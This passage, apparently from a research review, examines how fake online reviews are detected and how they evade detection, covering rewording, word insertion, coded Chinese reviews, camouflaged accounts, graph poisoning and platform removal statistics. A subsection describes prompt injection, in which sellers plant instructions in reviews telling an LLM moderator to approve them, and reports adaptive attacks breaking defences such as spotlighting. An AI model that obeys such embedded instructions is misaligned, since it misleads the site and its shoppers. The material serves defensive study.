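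| Many products, 50% machine-written | Classifier alone | 76.5% | 92.8% | 0.84 |
| | With Llama, no evidence | 76.0% | 93.7% | 0.84 |
| | With Llama and evidence | 80.7% | 88.3% | 0.84 |

The full system had higher precision and lower recall than the classifier alone on all three sets. These differences were statistically significant, but the changes in F1 were not. Adding Llama and the retrieved reviews therefore made the system flag fewer reviews without clearly making it better at detection. Raising the classifier's threshold might have done the same with almost no extra computation, but Kostin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this.

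The hotel reviews provide the best evidence that retrieval helped. The percentages correspond to a test of 1,200 reviews with 132 fakes. The classifier flagged 380 reviews, of which 81 were fake. Llama without retrieved evidence cut this to 212, of which 42 were fake. With the evidence, the system flagged only 125 reviews but still caught 44 fakes, reducing false alarms from 170 to 81. However, it missed two thirds of the fakes, and two thirds of the reviews it flagged were genuine. It classified 86% of the reviews correctly, while flagging nothing would have been correct for 89%. Kostin and colleagues conclude that the system shouldn't work alone in such conditions.

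The retrieved evidence made almost no difference on familiar reviews. Simply mixing the classifier's score with the share of fakes among the neighbours didn't improve F1 either, so Kostin and colleagues dropped it. Extra training helped much more than retrieval, raising the full system's F1 on the product reviews from 0.61 to 0.84.

The retrieved reviews are sometimes poor evidence. Without them, Llama labelled the restaurant review containing "GREAT CORN" fake. It changed its verdict when given evidence that only two of the 20 nearest reviews (10%) were fake. About 14% of the whole Yelp collection is labelled fake, so 20 reviews picked at random would include about three fakes, only one more than the nearest reviews did. Llama also corrected its verdict on the complaint about a repetitive book because none of the nearest reviews were fake, but those reviews came from a collection about restaurants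 and similar businesses, which has little bearing on a book. Evidence of this sort would push the model towards "genuine" in most cases, which may be why recall fell.

With the full prompt, between 80.5% and 100% of the explanations cited the retrieved evidence, compared with almost none under the simpler prompt. However, the full prompt told Llama to cite the evidence, so these figures mainly measure whether the model followed instructions. Kostin and colleagues didn't check whether the explanations used the evidence correctly or helped human moderators.

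Calling the LLM only in doubtful cases saves computing time, but the amount saved depends on the classifier. After the extra training, the system sent about 21% of the product reviews and 64% of the hotel reviews to Llama.

### The same model with more evidence

JARVIS's results look far better than those of the seven leading chatbots that Meng and colleagues tested on text alone, none of which beat chance. A stronger model is unlikely to explain the difference, because JARVIS uses a fairly small open language model. But the two studies used different reviews and different definitions of "fake", and Lu and colleagues didn't test their model on the suspicious review alone.

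Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *DGP*, made a fairer comparison by keeping the model the same. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,348 Yelp reviews, once with only the text of each review and once with added information about related reviews, which were linked by user, rating or month, as in FraudSquad's graph. The added information raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.84.

The best graph network in the study, which had no LLM, reached 0.82. A model without an LLM could therefore get most of the improvement over text alone by using the links between reviews.

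More evidence doesn't always help, because the review being checked can become a tiny part of the prompt. If a suspicious review and 100 related reviews are each 170 tokens long and the prompt includes them all in full, the suspicious review makes up only 1% of the text. Li, Hu and colleagues had a language model condense the related reviews into one short summary for each type of link, and added average ratings. With three ten-token summaries, the suspicious review would make up 85% of the text, not counting the ratings and instructions. Summaries of about ten tokens generally worked best. When the researchers told the summarising model to focus on signs of fraud, the AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.71 and the benefit of the evidence disappeared.

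The model also has to interpret the evidence it receives. In *Let Relations Speak*, a Qwen2.5 model read long lists of numbers describing an account or review and its neighbours. Without fine-tuning, its AUC was 0.51 on Amazon data and 0.41 on Yelp data. Fine-tuning on the same lists raised these figures to 0.84 and 0.71, so the lists contained useful information that the model couldn't use at first.

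Presenting the evidence in plain language isn't enough either. Tao and colleagues gave LLMs written summaries, and the LLMs scored close to chance on their own. The prompt told them not to treat a single weak sign as enough evidence. Unlike JARVIS, they had no records of devices or internet addresses, which public Yelp data doesn't include and which may be among the most useful records at JD.com.

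### When the file is incomplete

An LLM with an incomplete file may invent plausible details to fill the gaps. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (Du, Li and Huang, 2026) reports this problem with appeals by sellers that an online shop had taken action against. One human reviewer had rejected each appeal, and a second had looked at it again. The second reviewer often reached a different decision because of an additional check, such as looking up a supplier in a registry, rather than better reasoning about the same documents. An LLM that saw only the original file couldn't know the result of that check, but might still write that the supplier's documents appeared authentic.

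Du and colleagues therefore made the model link each reason to a specific check and the evidence behind it. They also let it answer "request more information" and name the remaining checks. Agreement with the human experts rose from 70.8% to 87.5%, and to 95.8% when the system could also retrieve similar past cases. These figures match 17, 21 and 23 cases out of 24, so the test may have been very small. In live use, agreement was 96.3%. Part of the first gain could come from letting the system ask for more information, which is easier than always having to decide.

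A review site could use the same approach. If the file on the kettle review contained no delivery record, the model could request one instead of guessing whether the customer had received the kettle. Some facts would still be unavailable. For example, if a seller refunded a paid buyer through PayPal, the shop's records would not show the payment.

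## How fake reviews escape detection

Researchers have mostly tested detectors on fakes whose writers were not trying to evade them. A real seller can see which of its fake reviews stay up and change the text or the accounts that post it in the next batch. Classifiers also fail when nobody is trying to fool them, as Schäfer and colleagues' did on film reviews produced with unfamiliar prompts, but a seller looking for a weakness can keep trying until it finds one.

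| What the seller changes | Detectors mainly affected | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| The style of a generated review | Tests for machine writing, chatbots asked for a verdict | Customer reviews |
| The wording of somebody else's real review | Duplicate checks, tests for machine writing | Hotel reviews, news articles, other long texts |
| A few words or characters | Trained text classifiers | Spam email, and film reviews for a different task |
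| The spelling or script, so that outsiders can't read it | Any program that reads the text | Customer reviews, but not fake ones |
| An account's history, or the links in a graph | Graph detectors | Review data for disguised accounts, product and citation graphs for deliberate attacks |
| Instructions addressed to the moderator's model | LLM moderators | Documents of other kinds |

### Imitating a customer's style

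Machines could write passable reviews well before ChatGPT. In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems* (2017), Yao, Viswanath and colleagues trained a neural network on Yelp restaurant reviews to predict text one character at a time. A second program then swapped in words that suited the restaurant being reviewed. The fake reviews evaded the statistical detectors of the time. Survey readers couldn't reliably tell them from real reviews either, and rated them about as useful.

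Yao and colleagues also proposed a defence that detects generated reviews by how often each character appears. Training compresses a huge number of reviews into a limited number of weights, which loses information, so the generated text used characters in slightly different proportions from real text. A detector built on this difference worked well. An attacker could narrow the gap by training a larger network. The researchers argued that this would cost more than it was worth, but that no longer holds, because a seller can now rent a far larger model for almost nothing.

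Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, showed that an attacker needed little skill to produce convincing fake reviews. They gave GPT-2 a real review with the desired sentiment, had it write many more, and used a BERT classifier to discard any with the wrong sentiment. Eighty people judged the results as fluent as human reviews and identified the fakes little better than chance. Three detectors also struggled, including one that OpenAI had built for GPT-2's output.

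The chatbots that Meng and colleagues tested in 2025 missed most of the fake reviews disguised with casual wording and spelling mistakes. An obvious defence is to train a classifier on reviews disguised in the same way, but Meng and colleagues did not test how much this would help. This defence would probably work best while sellers kept using the same kind of disguise.

### Rewording a real review

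A seller can fake a review without inventing anything, by having a chatbot reword a genuine review of a similar product. For example, a customer's complaint about a kettle's sticking lid might reappear in new words on a rival's page. The review is fake because the account holder never had the experience it describes. It will get past a check for duplicates, and it keeps the concrete detail that often marks a genuine review.

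Hospitality.today's *Paraphrased fake reviews* (2025) summarises a study which found that detectors work reasonably well on reviews a model wrote from scratch but poorly on reworded ones. The study's own method, based on word patterns, scored over 90%. The summary doesn't name the researchers, but it probably describes a follow-up to Xylogiannopoulos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues' *ChatGPT paraphrased product reviews can confuse consumers and undermine their trust* (2024). That team noticed that two ChatGPT rewordings of the same TripAdvisor review resemble each other much more than they resemble the original.

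The team later applied the idea to BBC news. *The power of text similarity in identifying AI-LLM paraphrased documents* (Xylogiannopoulos, Xanthopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step method.

1. Find the original article that the suspicious text may come from.
2. Have ChatGPT reword the original, which produces a reference text.
3. Measure how much the reference has in common with the suspicious text and how much it has in common with the original, counting only shared runs of three or more words.
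4. If the reference is closer to the suspicious text, conclude that ChatGPT produced that text too.

The comparison takes place separately for each length of run, k, and the results are added up as votes:

total = Σ wₖvₖ

Here vₖ is +1 if the reference shares more k-word runs with the suspicious text and −1 otherwise, and wₖ is an optional weight. For one business article, vₖ was −1 for the four shortest lengths and +1 for six longer ones. The total was +2, which correctly indicated ChatGPT.

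The method was 96.2% accurate on 2,165 articles that ChatGPT and Gemini had each reworded. The test contained no articles that people had reworded, so that figure measures only how well the method distinguishes ChatGPT's rewordings from Gemini's. A seller who used Gemini would pass as "not ChatGPT", so a site would need a separate reference text from every popular model.

Step 1 is also much harder for a review site than for a news publisher, which can usually guess which of its articles somebody copied. The site has to search millions of reviews for an original that may be on another site. Searching for matching word sequences doesn't help much, because a reworded review shares few of them with its source, as *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) also notes. Searching with embeddings would work better. Even if the site finds the right original, it has little text to compare,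 because a 30-word review contains only 28 three-word sequences, while the BBC articles averaged more than 300 words.

Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues also tried RADAR, a general detector of machine writing from 2023. Its developers, Hu, Chen and Ho, used adversarial training, in which one model rewords machine-written text to get past the detector, the detector trains on the results, and the two keep adapting to each other. In the developers' tests, this made RADAR much better at recognising reworded text, but Xylogiannopoulos and colleagues found that it labelled almost all of ChatGPT's versions of the BBC articles as human. One likely reason is that the developers started from machine-written text, whereas a reworded news article, like a reworded review, keeps much of a human writer's content and structure.

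RADAR is old, and newer detectors are more sensitive to this kind of text. Pangram, for example, flagged most of the scientific abstracts that a language model had merely refined.

Rewording can also hide machine-written text. In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023) set the detector DetectGPT to wrongly flag 1% of human texts. It caught 70.3% of machine-written passages before rewording and 4.6% afterwards. They proposed that the company running a chatbot store everything the chatbot generates and search that record for close matches. This method caught between 80% and 97% of the reworded passages at the same false positive rate.

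These passages were much longer than most reviews. Like a watermark, the defence also needs the chatbot company's cooperation and would flag honest customers who used the chatbot.

### Changing a few words

A classifier adds up evidence, so a writer may be able to outweigh the suspicious parts of a text by adding innocent ones. Suppose a word-counting classifier computes z = 2 for a fake review, which gives a score of 0.88. If the seller adds words whose weights total −3, z falls to −1 and the score to 0.27, but shoppers would still read the same praise.

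In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) tested a way to evade email spam filters. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 to recognise spam, then altered spam messages by adding words or whole sentences typical of legitimate email. They chose the words by studying a simpler filter trained on the same emails, so the attack didn't require access to the BERT and GPT-2 filters.

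| Where the added text went | Share of spam missed |
|---|---|
| Nothing added | 0–11%, usually under 4% |
| At the end | 1–12% |
| After the first sentence | 27–53% |
| At the beginning | 100% |

Tang and Li suggest that the beginning matters most because the models use early text to interpret what follows. That can't be the whole explanation, since BERT uses the words on both sides of each token. A simpler explanation is that the filters process only the first 32 tokens of each message. Rare words usually take up several tokens each, so text inserted at the beginning could fill all 32 and leave no spam for the filter to process. This would explain why all 16 tests with text inserted at the beginning had a miss rate of exactly 100%, and why text inserted at the end made so little difference.

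A review classifier based on RoBERTa can usually process about 500 tokens, more than enough for nearly any customer review. The 100% figure is therefore weak evidence about reviews. Even the results for text placed after the first sentence may be partly due to the short limit.

Tang and Li did not test a defence. The usual one is adversarial training, in which the developer chooses the weights θ to make the loss small on the worst version of each text:

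minimise over θ: average of max loss(θ, x′, y), where x′ is any permitted alteration of x

It is hard to find the word substitutions most likely to fool a classifier. If each word of a 30-word review has four possible substitutes, the review has 5³⁰ versions, or nearly a billion trillion. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) avoided checking each one by calculating an upper limit on the classifier's loss across all versions. They tested classifiers that sort film reviews into positive and negative. When an attacker chose the substitutions, a classifier trained using this limit was right about 75% of the time. An ordinary classifier was right about 10% of the time, and one whose training data included some altered reviews was right well under half the time.

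The protection covers only the substitutions the developer anticipated. It also depends on the label staying the same after the change. That is a safe assumption for sentiment when "good" becomes "great", and even safer for fake reviews, because the writer still hasn't used the product however the review is worded.

### Reviews written in code

Some reviewers disguise their meaning so that only certain readers can follow it. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (Wan, Li and Huang, 2026) examines Chinese-language reviews of American businesses on Google Maps. The title comes from a pun on *bu hao chi*, Chinese for "not tasty", which when spoken quickly sounds like *bao chi*, which can mean "newspaper eat". A Chinese speaker can work out the warning, but a restaurant owner who relies on machine translation sees nonsense.

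Other reviewers replace characters with emoji, Latin letters or similar-looking characters. Of the 7,744 reviews in the dataset, 900 contain coded language, but the practice is rare. Wan and colleagues found it in only 19 of the 5,391 restaurant reviews they read, or 0.35%.

Five language models were given a definition and some examples, and asked which reviews contained coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 did best, with 77% precision and 79% recall. Llama 3.1 8B had 35% precision and 68% recall. If the test covered the whole dataset, DeepSeek's false positive rate was about 3%. Its precision would then be only about 8% at the natural rate, where 0.35% of reviews are coded. The real figure might be somewhat better, because the dataset contains many ordinary reviews that look coded.

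The models also guessed each review's star rating from its text. The table gives the mean squared error, in which a guess one star off counts as 1 and a guess two stars off counts as 4.

| Model | Ordinary reviews | Coded reviews | Coded reviews after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 1.90 | 1.27 |
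| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 1.30 | 0.89 |

The decoding defence used a dictionary to replace each coded expression with its meaning. It helped the two small models a lot, GPT-5 mini somewhat, and Gemini and DeepSeek hardly at all. The dictionary came from the same reviews, so it contained every expression it needed. A real site would have more trouble keeping its dictionary up to date, because 111 of the 184 coded expressions appeared only once.

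Most of the people who wrote in code were probably honest customers, some of them worried that a business would retaliate against an open complaint, and none of this evidence shows anyone using code to post fake reviews. The writers also rarely hid criticism under a high rating, as Wan and colleagues found only seven negative reviews with four or five stars. The main risk is therefore that a fake-review detector will flag honest customers, because their text may look like gibberish or seem not to match their rating. Misspellings and lookalike characters could also hide a fake review. Wan and colleagues cite research in which such substitutions made toxic Chinese text harder to detect.

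### Accounts that look normal

A graph detector scores a review partly by its neighbours in the graph, so a seller can try to add less suspicious neighbours. If a detector simply averaged suspicion scores, an account with five reviews scored at 0.9 would look very suspicious. Adding 20 harmless reviews scored at 0.1 would lower the average to 0.26. A language model can easily write the extra reviews, but on a site that records purchases the account must also buy 20 products. The paid buyers whom brokers recruit on Facebook don't need this trick, because their ordinary shopping history is real.

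One defence is to use only the most informative neighbours. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2020) trained a network to select them, and it outperformed ordinary graph networks on Yelp and Amazon review data. The test covered only disguises already in the data, not those of a seller who knew about the defence. TH-GNN, the detector built for accounts run by LLM agents, is designed to use timing for the same purpose, but its reported results are doubtful.

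Attackers can also tamper with the data the detector learns from, which researchers call poisoning. In *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, Ma, Wang and Yan (2026) tested six attacks that add or remove links and three that alter the text. They ran these on 24 graph networks that represent text by embeddings, and on simpler networks that use older features such as word counts. None of their four graphs concerns review fraud. The closest one links Amazon products that people buy together, and the task is to sort the products into 47 categories.

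In one attack, the researchers changed up to five links for each of a set of chosen products, which lowered a simple network's accuracy on those products from about 85% to 75%. With the best embeddings, the same network's accuracy fell only from about 89% to 86%. An attack on the whole graph, which changed up to a fifth of all links, had less effect, lowering accuracy from about 66% to 64% for the simple network and from about 85% to 83% for the network with embeddings. A seller would prefer the targeted attack anyway, because it cares only about how the detector classifies its own products.

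Ma and colleagues attribute the protection to the text, which still carries useful information when the links are misleading. Text may not help much with fake reviews, because a paid buyer's review may contain very little evidence of whether it is honest, whereas a product description makes clear whether the product is a kettle or a book. A detector that can't rely on its links would then have less other evidence to use.

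The attacks were also stronger than most sellers could manage. The researchers assumed the attacker could see the whole graph and add or remove links. A seller can add links by posting reviews but can't delete links between other people's reviews. However, the products the researchers chose all had more than ten links already, and a new account with only two or three would be easier to disguise.

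Ma and colleagues also propose using embeddings to clean a graph before training. This made the networks substantially more robust, and some did better on the cleaned graph than on the unattacked one. This step might be less effective on a review graph, where the camouflage consists of genuine-looking reviews of real products.

### Instructions to the moderator

If a site asks a chatbot whether a review is fake, the review becomes part of the prompt. A seller can include an instruction to approve the review, perhaps in a form that shoppers won't notice. This attack, known as prompt injection, works because the model receives the site's instructions and the review as one sequence of tokens. A fine-tuned classifier such as RoBERTa isn't vulnerable in the same way, because it doesn't follow instructions and scores the inserted text like the rest of the review.

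Systems that retrieve evidence have more places where instructions to the model can enter. JARVIS adds similar reviews from other accounts to the evidence, so an instruction in one review could affect the verdict on another. It also uses a model to describe customers' photographs, so writing inside a picture might get into the prompt.

In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding hidden instructions in 17 research papers, addressed to any AI system that a scientist might use to assess them. A fake review could contain similar instructions to the LLM that moderates it, but the success rate is uncertain because the best-known experiments involve documents, emails and web pages rather than customer reviews.

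One defence is to mark the outside text, for example by putting a special character between its words, and tell the model never to obey the marked text. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, reported that this cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to under 2%. But those attacks were not designed to overcome the marking. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences, including this one, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 had originally seemed almost perfect.

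Newer models may be less likely to follow instructions written into a review, but a site shouldn't rely on the model alone. It can run a separate classifier over each review to look for text addressed to a machine. Such text is good evidence that the review is fake, because a genuine customer has hardly any reason to write to the moderation software.

### A limit on detecting machine writing

Most of these attacks exploit faults in particular detectors, which a developer might repair. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, asked how well even a perfect detector could do. Their answer depends on the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum in the formula for a text classifier's best possible accuracy. If M(x) and H(x) are the probabilities that a language model and a person write exactly the text x, then

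TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|

TV runs from 0, when both are equally likely to write any given text, to 1, when they never write the same thing.

Whatever set of texts a detector flags, the model's chance of writing one of them can exceed a person's by at most TV. This gives

share of machine-written texts caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

The AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share caught against the false positive rate, in a square with sides of 1. The inequality rules out a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting its area leaves

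AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = ½ + TV − TV²/2

For TV = 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. For TV = 0.5, it is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Highest possible accuracy on a balanced test | Most machine-written texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 60% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% | 91% |

Sadasivan and colleagues argue that better language models will write more like people, so the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text will shrink and detection will become little better than guessing. The mathematics is sound, but it doesn't establish how large TV is or whether it is falling. Developers train chatbots to be clear and helpful, which is different from imitating the average customer. The best commercial detectors have reached an AUC of about 0.995 on generated Amazon reviews, which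 requires a TV of at least 0.9 for those reviews. A seller can presumably lower TV considerably by deliberately imitating customers or rewording their reviews.

### Many reviews from one source

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a detector often has more than one text to work with. If a single source produces several independent texts, small differences between human and machine writing add up, and the total variation distance (TV) between whole collections approaches 1 as the number of texts grows. The number needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the distance between the distributions of individual human and machine texts. If that distance is halved, detection is still possible but takes about four times as many texts.

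Suppose the best possible test flags 60% of machine-written reviews and 40% of human ones. The total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of review is then 0.2, and a site judging a single review can be right only 60% of the time. If it has 11 reviews that all come from the same source, it can go with the majority result and be right 75% of the time. This rises to 85% with 25 reviews and 98% with 101.

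Testing reviews in groups helps even more when a site wants few false alarms. At a false positive rate of 1%, no detector in this example could catch more than 21% of machine-written reviews tested one at a time. If the site collects 100 reviews from each source and flags the source when at least 52 test positive, it will catch about 96% of the machine sources and wrongly flag about 1% of the human ones.

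A site may be able to classify the combined reviews of an account or a campaign even when it can't classify one short review. But few accounts have 100 reviews, so the site will usually have to pool reviews from many accounts, and it needs some other reason to think they belong together, such as shared products, dates or devices. The reviews must also be reasonably independent. A hundred reviews generated from one script are easy to connect, but they don't provide a hundred separate pieces of evidence about who wrote them. If people wrote half the reviews in the campaign, the average difference between its text and ordinary human writing is halved, and the site needs about four times as many reviews to detect it.

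*Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) uses only public information to look for campaigns on Amazon. It estimates that nearly a fifth of five-star reviews, and about an eighth of those with a verified purchase, belong to groups that show strong evidence of coordinated recruitment. A review in such a group isn't necessarily fake. The reviews date from 2023 or earlier, so people presumably wrote most of them, and a test for machine-written text would have missed nearly all the campaigns.

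### Fakes written by people

Both theoretical results compare machine-written text with human text, so they don't apply to fake reviews that people write, no matter how many a site collects. They also leave out evidence beyond the text.

The same algebra applies if M and H stand for the texts of fake and genuine reviews, but TV is then a different quantity, and nobody knows its value. In Soldner and colleagues' experiment, a classifier was 60% accurate on phone owners' positive reviews. Since accuracy can't exceed ½ + TV/2, TV was probably at least about 0.2 in that experiment.

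Pooling all of a product's reviews may help here too. In a study by He and colleagues, word counts from pooled reviews identified products with bought reviews fairly well. Those reviews dated from 2020 or earlier, so people rather than language models had almost certainly written them. However, some of the products may have been identifiable from the kind of product they were, and pooling can't help when a restaurant owner posts only one fake review of his own restaurant.

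## From a score to a decision to remove a review

A detector's score has no effect until a site decides how to act on it. The simplest policy is to remove every review that scores above a threshold and publish the rest. With a higher threshold, the site removes fewer genuine reviews but publishes more fake ones.

### One detector on three sites

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake reviews and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. The table shows how it would classify 10,000 reviews on three sites with different shares of fakes.

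| Share of reviews that are fake | Fakes flagged | Genuine reviews flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 11% | 990 | 445 | 69% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |

For the second site, the calculation is

precision = (0.9 × 0.11) / (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 0.89) = 0.099 / 0.1435 = 69%

The detector has the same error rates on all three sites, but on the third, honest customers wrote 495 of the 585 flagged reviews.

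The first row resembles the balanced test sets that many researchers use, so the precision they report is higher than most sites would get. A site can use the recall and false positive rate from such a test to recalculate precision for its own share of fakes. But it has to estimate that share, and both rates may be worse on its own reviews.

To reach a precision P with recall r and base rate b, a detector needs a false positive rate no higher than

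f = rb(1 − P) / (P(1 − b))

To reach 99% precision at 90% recall, a detector can wrongly flag at most 0.11% of genuine reviews on a site where 11% of reviews are fake, and 0.009%, or about one in 11,000, on a site where 1% are fake. The Chicago hotel corpus has only 800 genuine reviews, so even a detector that made no mistakes on it might fall far short of this standard.

Balanced training data also inflates the scores themselves. Suppose that a score s is an accurate probability on a set that is half fake, and that the site's reviews otherwise resemble those in the set. The probability p that a review on the site is fake then follows from

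p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

A score of 0.9 corresponds to a 53% probability on the site with 11% fakes and an 8% probability on the site with 1%.

### Publishing, holding and removing

The right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If G is the harm done by removing a genuine review and L the harm done by leaving a fake one up, removal does less harm on average when

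p > G / (G + L)

A site that considers a wrongful removal nine times as harmful as a missed fake should remove a review only if it is at least 90% likely to be fake. With a single threshold, the site would publish a review that is 89% likely to be fake just as it would a genuine one.

Sites avoid this by responding in several ways. The table below shows an invented policy for the 10,000 reviews on the site with 11% fakes. The top three rows together contain the 990 fakes and 445 genuine reviews that the detector flagged.

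| Score | Fake | Genuine | Share fake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 600 | 6 | 99% | Remove |
| High | 250 | 89 | 74% | Hold until a person has checked it |
| Doubtful | 140 | 350 | 29% | Publish, but leave the stars out of the average |
| Low | 110 | 8,455 | 1% | Publish |

Automatic removal now affects six honest customers instead of 445, but it catches only 55% of the fakes. At five minutes per case, the 339 held reviews would take staff about 28 hours to check. The site would have to revisit the policy if the share of fakes changed. If fakes fell to 1% of all reviews, they would make up 89% of the top row instead of 99%.

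The staff also need evidence beyond the text, such as the records of linked accounts and devices that JD.com gives its checkers.

Amazon describes a similar division. It posts most reviews immediately, blocks or removes those it is confident are fake, and sends suspicious ones to investigators who look for further evidence. According to Tripadvisor (2025), 87.8% of its reviews in 2024 met its automated standards, its software rejected 7.3%, and 4.9% went to moderators. Moderators eventually handled 13.5% of all reviews, some of them after publication.

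Yelp uses "not recommended" as an intermediate category, and the public can still read the reviews in it. Yelp's software put 17% of the reviews from 2025 there.

A site can also act on a whole business page, which often makes sense because the evidence for a campaign can be much stronger than the evidence against any one review. Yelp placed 363 alerts on pages in 2025 after finding many suspicious positive reviews from one internet address, or reviewers with possible links to groups that trade reviews. *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* (Samantaray, 2026) reports that Google responds to a sudden spike in spam by removing the fakes, pausing new reviews and showing a banner that explains the pause. This would help a shop hit by a run of one-star ratings, but customers would have to wait to post genuine reviews.

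### What the platforms disclose

Trustpilot published its 2026 Trust Report in November. Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026) and NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) give the report's main figures. The table compares them with the latest figures from Tripadvisor, Yelp, Google and Amazon.

| Site | Year | Reviews | Removed or blocked | What the count covers |
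|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 2025 | 70 million submitted | 7.8 million | Reviews the company judged fake |
| Tripadvisor | 2024 | 31.1 million submitted | 2.7 million | Reviews the company judged fraudulent |
| Yelp | 2025 | About 22 million submitted | 11% | Violations of any content rule, and reviews from closed accounts |
| Google Maps | 2025 | Over 1 billion published | Over 292 million | Violations of any policy |
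| Amazon | 2025 | Not given | "Hundreds of millions" | Suspected fakes blocked in advance |

These counts are hard to compare because the companies count different things. Google's count includes reviews that broke some other rule, such as a ban on offensive language. Tripadvisor's includes reviews by real guests if the hotel rewarded its staff for collecting them, and 360,000 of the reviews it removed had links to such schemes. Amazon has become less precise, giving a figure of more than 275 million for 2024.

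Trustpilot's 11% figure probably slightly overstates the share of new reviews that the company judged fake. It compares the 7.8 million reviews removed in 2025 with the 70 million submitted that year. But in a March statement to investors, Trustpilot (2026) said that the 7.8 million "included 9% of total reviews submitted in the year", which would be about 6.3 million. The other 1.5 million were presumably older reviews.

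Trustpilot removed 4.5 million reviews in 2024, or 7.4% of submissions, up from 6.1% in 2023, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*. The increase could reflect more fakes, better detection or stricter rules. Tripadvisor's count of fake reviews more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, but Becky Foley, its head of trust and safety, said the number of fakes had not doubled. In NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*, Foley attributes the rise mainly to better detection and partly to a tougher policy on rewards for reviews.

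### What the counts cannot show

A removal count mixes fakes that the site caught with genuine reviews that it removed by mistake, and leaves out the fakes it missed. The share removed is

share removed = rb + f(1 − b)

Very different situations can produce the same 11%:

| Recall | False positive rate | Share of reviews that are fake | Share of removed reviews that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
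| 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 50% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| 90% | 5% | 7% | 42% |

In the last case, about 3.3 million of Trustpilot's 7.8 million removals would have been mistakes. There is no evidence that Trustpilot's error rate is anywhere near that high, but the published count of removals can't rule it out.

An outsider can test for missed fakes by buying some. The British consumer group Which? signed up with brokers who offered to post reviews on Google. Which? reports in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* that the bought reviews appeared, although Google had told the group that it scans every review before publication. A regulator could directly estimate recall for that type of fake by buying a few hundred reviews this way and counting how many survived.

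Wrongful removals are harder to study from outside because the removed reviews are no longer visible. Rijo (2026), in *Google Maps businesses lose 1.95% of new reviews in 7 days*, describes an attempt by Reviewflowz, which sells review-management software. Every morning for two weeks in August 2026, the company collected all the reviews on about 9,000 randomly chosen business profiles in the United States and Europe. Of 25,895 new reviews, 1.95% disappeared within a week. One-star reviews, reviews by first-time reviewers and reviews on nearly perfect profiles were the most likely to disappear.

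A new account with one angry review could belong to a rival or to a customer with a strong reason to write for the first time, so the pattern is consistent with both good detection and unfair treatment of newcomers. The study's data don't show which removals were right. They also exclude reviews that Google blocked before publication, and reviewers may have deleted some of the missing reviews themselves.

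The site itself could better estimate how many removals were mistakes by taking a random sample of removed reviews and asking the reviewers for proof of their experience. If it found no mistakes among n removals, it could be 95% confident that the true share of mistakes was below about 3/n, or about 1% for a sample of 300. Some honest customers would not reply or would have lost the receipt, so the site would still need to decide how to count unresolved cases.

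The counts also don't show how much language models contributed. Trustpilot made 91% of its removals automatically, but "automatic" could describe anything from an LLM to a rule that blocks an internet address. The company says that in 2024 it introduced generative AI to analyse reviews. Amazon says it uses LLMs alongside graph networks and other models to look for anomalies in its data, but it doesn't say what share of its removals LLMs account for. Google names its Gemini models as a tool for catching bad edits to place names, not fake reviews. According to Foley, Tripadvisor's system relies less and less on a review's text and more on how somebody posted it.

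Tripadvisor and Yelp ban AI-generated reviews even if the experience was real, so their counts of these reviews can include genuine ones. Tripadvisor removed 214,000 AI-generated reviews in 2024, and Yelp filtered out nearly 500,000 suspected ones in 2025, about 2% of its submissions. Foley said most AI-written reviews on Tripadvisor are not fake and come from ordinary travellers who want more polished prose. Tripadvisor removes them anyway, to avoid what Foley calls a "sea of sameness".

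### The American rule

US law distinguishes between machine-written and fake reviews. The *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials*, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought into force in October 2024, bans buying or selling fake reviews. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, and some reviews by company insiders who hide their connection.

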